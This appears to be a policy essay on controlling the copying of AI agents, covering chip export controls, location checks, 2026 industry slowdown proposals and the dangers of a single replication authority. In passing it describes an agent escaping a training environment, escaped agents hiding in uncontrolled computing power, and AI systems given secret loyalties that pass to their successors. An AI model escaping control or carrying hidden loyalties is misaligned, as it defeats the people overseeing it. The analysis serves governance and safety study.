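A disk can store a trillion-parameter model, but running it at a useful speed takes several expensive chips that few companies can make. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Most of the designs come from American companies, above all Nvidia. A handful of governments could therefore decide who gets the chips, if they agreed.

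The United States already restricts sales to China. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind, largely because of these controls. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

Smugglers bring banned chips into China despite export controls, and new front companies appear as fast as officials can blacklist the old ones. China also makes its own chips and has good reason to improve them. Export controls also don't affect the small models that run on household devices, because those models don't need advanced chips.

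### What could inspectors check abroad?

Governments could learn a lot about another country's data centres without access to them. A large centre uses as much electricity as a town, and satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment. Sales records show roughly how many chips have gone to each country.

Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, which the chip signs and returns. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since networks can be slow for many reasons, and a smuggler can leave the chip offline. But inspectors could then ask about the chips that replied slowly or not at all. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location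 checks for exported AI chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it among three bills that Amodei supports.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. One data centre might be running a thousand large agents while another, with the same chips and electricity bill, runs a million small ones. Agents give off nothing like CFC-11 that a foreign laboratory could measure, so an inspector needs access to the operator's records and some way to check that they are genuine.

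Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. These are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee, like the supervisors that some regulators place in banks. They could check how many agents a company runs and what those agents inherit. But a foreign government would have to let them in, and a company with several data centres might not show them every one.

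### The proposals of November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November 2026 about how capable AI becomes and how quickly. The proposals don't address how many copies run, but they give some idea of how much restraint a leading company will accept while its rivals continue.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI. After training a significantly better model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.

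Anthropic has started on a smaller scale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

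In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that all labs would share these limits, and that each would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

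OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten, and better models have lower scores. A limit on capability would restrain the most capable models but wouldn't stop a weaker one from copying itself.

Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind. They say that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

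In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people at leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### How much does one company's delay achieve?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

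The waiting periods do more, provided companies keep using them as AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones:

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
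|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Since all these figures come from the same group's modelling, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Still, it is plausible that the delays would be small, because during each wait researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

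Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The estimates don't rule out a company doing more alone. Anthropic could have chosen to wait longer. But if its rivals are only a few months behind, it would probably lose its lead by waiting a year, and customers would build their next agents on another company's model.

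### Can a leader afford to hold back?

A country may be better able than a company to slow down alone. Parrack argues that the United States seems able to accept a slowdown because its real advantage over China is computing power, not a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the work, a country with nine times the computing power can run more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

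A leader's margin lasts longer if precautions take a fixed share of its computing power than if they slow its growth. Suppose safety checks use 10% of the leader's computing power. Its nine-to-one advantage falls to about eight to one and stays there. If the rules instead slow growth, so that the leader's computing power rises by 80% a year while its rival's doubles, the advantage shrinks by a tenth every year. The rival would still need about 21 years to draw level. So if Bostrom's argument holds, a leader with a large margin would lose it slowly, as long as the rival can't speed up.

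However, China might speed up. If the ratio of its computing power to America's grew by 40% a year, for instance because export controls failed, America's nine-to-one advantage would disappear in about six and a half years. If the ratio doubled every year, the advantage would last just over three. Parrack considers this risk, and also that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. Pooling could matter a lot, since no single American company has the whole country's advantage.

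Lifland argues that a domestic slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

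The two sides are using different measures of the lead. The three-month gap that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the time it takes to catch up with an existing capability, while nine to one is an advantage in how many agents a country can build and run. The second measure seems more relevant to controls on copying, because a country doesn't need the smartest agents to inspect the ones it has. A wealthy leader could probably afford signature checks, lineage records and limits on copying within its own borders. It would have a harder time staying ahead if it also stopped improving its models for several years.

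### Would a coalition be enough?

The countries that control the supply of advanced chips could do more together than any one of them could alone. They could sell chips only to buyers who agreed to check signatures, keep records of running agents and admit inspectors. Like the European ports, they wouldn't need worldwide authority, because foreign operators would have to come to them for chips.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that accepted the rules could trade with the members again. American chip controls offer China no similar deal, because they are meant to keep it behind. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should defend their advantage in computing power, and Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping the controls. If the controls stay, China would gain little besides its own safety from accepting limits on copying. Offering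 it chips in return would give it a stronger reason to accept, but would also shrink the lead that lets the United States exercise restraint without falling behind.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks on this scale cannot be confined to one coalition. It calls for a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It also recommends borrowing from arms control, which has had to verify promises between governments that distrust each other.

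Any such agreement is a long way off. Before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress advised them to start discussing a slowdown but told readers not to expect a treaty. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries respond to an escaped agent, since neither wants its computers hijacked, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

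Without a world authority, a coalition that controlled the supply of chips could probably still restrain copying in large data centres for some years. It would have less control over chips it had already sold, and its control would weaken as China made better chips. It would have almost no control over small agents that run on ordinary computers, because anyone in any country can start one from files that are already public.

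## What are the dangers of giving one body this power?

A coalition that can refuse chips to people who break its rules on copying can also refuse them to people it dislikes. A national regulator that licenses agents or revokes their signatures can misuse those powers in the same way. Either body could also do harm without bad intentions.

### What control over copying gives an authority

Whoever decides which agents may run gains some influence over newspapers, law firms and election campaigns, because agents can do almost any office work. Most regulators govern only one kind of activity. A food inspector can close a restaurant but has no say over the owner's newspaper or political party. Suppose an opposition party relies on 10,000 agents to study policy and answer voters' questions. If the authority revoked their signature, citing a dangerous flaw, most of the party's work would stop that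 day, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the flaw was real.

The authority would also have access to a great deal of private information. Counting chips reveals fairly little about anyone, but checking what copies inherit means reading prompts and memories, which can contain business plans, medical questions and private letters. Small models run on household devices, so complete control would have to include devices in people's homes.

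Bostrom has defended something like this for extreme cases. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that some future invention could devastate civilization unless governments become much better at preventing it. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he writes that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers. He adds that the strength of this reason for adopting them depends on how likely the hypothesis is.

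### Seizing power with AI help

People who seize a government by force have always needed helpers, who might refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only the leader. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems could pass it on when they help design their successors. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and hack better than anyone who might resist.

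A replication authority would be well placed to do any of this. It would probably run a large fleet of inspecting agents, approve the designs that everyone else runs, and test powerful agents before the public could use them. Signature checks would help protect a secret loyalty, because if an official slipped one into an approved agent, every computer that followed the rules would run that agent and reject any repaired version.

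Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the head of an AI company or an army could attempt one without any replication authority. Davidson and his colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several bodies access to the most capable ones. The second is hard to combine with an authority that makes the final decision on every agent.

### Capture by the companies

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, which economists now call regulatory capture. His theory explains why companies often prefer restrictions on new competitors to subsidies. Suppose a government splits $100 million a year equally among AI developers. Four developers would get $25 million each, but if the money attracted 16 more, each would get only $5 million. A rule that keeps newcomers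 out avoids this problem for the original four.

Some of Stigler's examples involve rules that looked like safety measures. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. An AI industry could seek a similar rule, such as a low limit on copies for any developer without a five-year safety record. If the authority gave out free shares based on past use, as Alaska did with halibut, existing companies would gain without having to ask.

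Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his main statistical evidence has another possible explanation. States where trains travelled further allowed heavier trucks, and Stigler attributed this to the railways' influence. But those states may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks are less dangerous on empty roads. Within a few years of his article, the United States also deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. ProMarket (2021) concludes that industry plausibly acquired some regulation, but that too many cases don't fit the theory.

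Better evidence comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to work for firms that file patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Their summary for the Cato Institute, which covers more than a million applications, puts the difference at 12.6–17.6%. Those patents also received 21–27% fewer citations, which suggests they were weaker. The office assigns applications roughly at random, so the examiners weren't just choosing the good ones. They were also lenient towards other firms near their future employer, where they might have hoped to find work.

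This can happen without a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that banning such moves could discourage talented people from becoming examiners. An AI authority would have a worse version of this problem, because the people who can judge an agent's code are the people AI companies most want to hire.

Companies might also overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on possible US rules for AI and found little sign of it. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is mildly reassuring, but public comments can't show whose advice officials followed or what companies told them in private meetings.

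### Rulers and values that never change

Bad governments usually end, but the economist Bryan Caplan asks in an extract on Econlib (2005) whether the worst ones had to end or ended by luck. The Soviet Union and China both became much less brutal after a dictator died, so a regime that wants to last has to produce successors who share its beliefs. If it shuts future leaders off from the outside world, it falls behind freer countries, but if it doesn't, they may lose faith in the system. A world government could shut its future leaders off without falling behind, because there would be no freer countries.

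Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, but he makes a similar point about bad ones. A badly run state may lose people to emigration, or reform after seeing its neighbours do better. Neither can happen to a singleton, because it has no neighbours. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger.

Caplan considers any technology that solves the succession problem especially dangerous, and copying agents exactly might solve it. In 2022 Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for an extremely long time, because computers can store many copies of an agent and correct any that change. A dictator's heirs may turn out to be reformers, but ten million signed copies of a loyal agent would all stay loyal, because the signature checks that keep harmful variants from arising would also prevent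 any change in the agents' loyalty.

In a later extract published on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admits that this estimate involves guesswork, and he made it long before today's AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that concentrated power could become permanent if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

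Well-meaning rulers could also lock in the values of their time. If an authority in 1800 had approved only agents that shared the moral views of most governments then, those agents would have accepted slavery and opposed votes for women. An authority that tests agents for good values today would have to leave room for people to discover that some of those values are wrong.

### One mistake, everywhere

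On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand. An authority whose instructions reached every computer that runs agents could cause a larger failure of the same kind, for example by revoking the wrong signature.

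Whether one authority is safer than several depends on the type of mistake. If a single world regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly banning a useful agent, there is a 10% chance that everyone loses it. With ten independent regulators with the same error rate, one on average will still ban it, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, and people can see from the countries that allow the agent that the ban was a mistake.

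Suppose each regulator has a 10% chance of approving an agent that will escape and spread worldwide. With ten regulators, the chance that at least one approves it is 65%. So the argument for a single authority is strongest for agents that can spread by themselves, and quite weak for ordinary commercial ones.

### An authority that needs the agents it polices

If a human inspector can properly examine five agents a day, checking a million agents once a year takes about 800 inspectors, and checking a billion takes about 800,000. An authority would therefore have to use AI inspectors and would come to depend on them.

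*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Governments have had to consider their citizens' wishes to some extent because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the government's work, other states could become less responsive too. Elections and oversight boards might survive, but people would find AI decisions too complex to review without help from more AI.

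A replication authority would face this risk early. If it were funded by fees for running agents, every agent it banned would cut its budget. It would also have to choose which of its own inspectors to copy, and if it chose those that cleared the most cases, it would select for inspectors that passed nearly everything. The token market in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues similarly selected for calculators that did very little calculation. Inspectors built on the same model as the agents they inspect might also share their blind spots.

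*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An authority that slowed the spread of agents would interrupt some of that progress, so it might delay disempowerment for society as a whole even as it came to depend on AI itself. It could reduce this dependence by having people recheck a random sample of cases from scratch. Even 800 human inspectors could recheck a million cases a year, enough to notice if the AI inspectors were getting worse, though not to catch every bad agent.

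### Would leaving selection alone be any safer?

People who favour central control reply that unchecked selection can also concentrate power. In the two-type model, type A ends up as nearly the whole population. If one company owned type A, it would run nearly all the world's agents, and no voter would have had a say. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to take control away from people, because those who insist on keeping humans in charge will lose to those who don't. Bostrom argues that a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more fairly than one created by whoever wins the competition.

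This is a serious reply, but it is weaker if thousands of firms each run their own copies of A, because power could then stay fairly spread out even though the agents were all alike. A winning company would also have governments above it, at least until it grew strong enough to ignore them, whereas a world authority would have nobody above it from the start.

Caplan thinks people underrate doing nothing. He observes that few problems proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government that does more damage than the original danger. His advice works best for problems that grow slowly enough for people to wait and see, so it is riskier for an escaped agent that keeps copying itself.

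Greater control over the world's computing power leaves escaped agents fewer places to hide, but it also increases the harm if someone misuses that control. If an authority reaches 95% of this computing power, an escaped agent can hide in the other 5%, but so can AI agents working for a banned newspaper. Extending control to that 5% would remove the hiding place for both.

The longer an authority holds this power, the more likely it is that someone will abuse it. If the authority has a 1% chance each year of falling into the hands of someone who would abuse it, the chance of this happening within 50 years is about 39%. Near-complete control is therefore easier to justify for a few months, to wipe out a particular escaped lineage, than permanently. Safeguards against misuse can lower the risk, but each one also makes the authority slower or limits its reach.

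### A narrow job and divided keys

The simplest safeguard is to limit the authority's powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material and has no say over a country's other industries, so no government has had to fear that it would take over. But until the 1990s its inspectors mostly checked the sites that countries had declared. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme, partly at Tuwaitha, which inspectors regularly visited, and the agency learned how far the programme had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. A stronger agreement from 1997 lets inspectors look more widely, but only in countries that accept it. An AI authority confined to large data centres would similarly miss agents on small machines.

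Another option is to divide control so that nobody can act alone. The internet's address book, which turns names into numerical addresses, has relied since 2010 on a master digital key. Two secure sites hold copies, and each site has seven outside volunteers who can help unlock the key. At least three of the seven must normally attend in person. There is no known case of anyone misusing the key, but the process is slow. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed one session by several days. The delay did no harm because staff prepare signatures months ahead, but an authority chasing an escaped agent couldn't wait that long.

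How many keyholders should have to agree? Suppose there are seven, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency:

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that enough are corrupt to misuse the power | Chance that too few are in reach to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

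Requiring three or five of the seven keys is much better than giving one person sole control, since that person would be corrupt 10% of the time and out of reach 10% of the time. Requiring five keys instead of three makes misuse harder, but it also makes it more likely that too few keyholders can be reached when they are needed. An authority could use both thresholds, with three keys to pause an agent for a week and five to delete it. The figures depend on the keyholders failing independently, which is unlikely if one government appoints all seven.

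### Courts, auditors and expiry dates

Since 1978 US officials have needed a special court's permission for certain kinds of intelligence surveillance. Between 1979 and 2012 the court turned down only 11 of about 34,000 requests, though it required changes to some others. It works in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 2006 it allowed the government to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and two years later an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the collection.

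Auditors found problems the special court had missed. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 29 of the FBI's applications. It was able to review the supporting files for 25 of them, and found apparent errors in all 25. The FBI couldn't produce the files for the other four. The department later judged nearly all the errors minor. Judges who hear from both sides and auditors who can open any file would protect agents' owners better than a secret court would.

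Courts take time, so in an emergency American officials may begin surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days. An AI authority could follow the same rule when it stops an agent, and restart the agent if the judges weren't persuaded. A week offline could still ruin a small company, so the authority should have to compensate companies whose agents it wrongly stops.

The law used to collect the phone records also had an expiry date. Congress passed it in 2001 and meant the power to last until the end of 2005, but kept renewing it. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the power lapse in 2020. The deadlines forced Congress to debate the power, but they took years to have much effect.

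An expiry date can also end a programme that people still want. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme that protected about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites from terrorists, and federal inspectors lost their authority to enforce its rules. An AI authority could limit this risk by putting an expiry date only on its most dangerous powers. For example, its power to delete agents might expire every two years unless renewed, while companies' duty to keep lineage records stayed in force.

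### Several authorities at once

Overlapping authorities can correct one another when they judge for themselves. The American aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Regulators in most other countries mostly accepted its work instead of doing their own, so they didn't prevent the two crashes that killed 346 people within five months. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, other regulators made their own judgements and acted faster than the American one. China grounded the plane on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

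Independent checking takes longer. Europe carried out its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the United States did. A two-month delay could matter for an agent that models a new drug or runs a hospital's schedule.

Overlapping regulators do harm when companies can choose between them. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Congress later abolished the office. Something similar happened when ship owners could choose their flag.

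Several AI authorities would therefore work better if an agent needed approval in every territory where it ran, and each authority could stop it only in its own. No single body could then stop an opposition party's agents worldwide. But an agent banned in one country could keep running in another, a gap that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to close.
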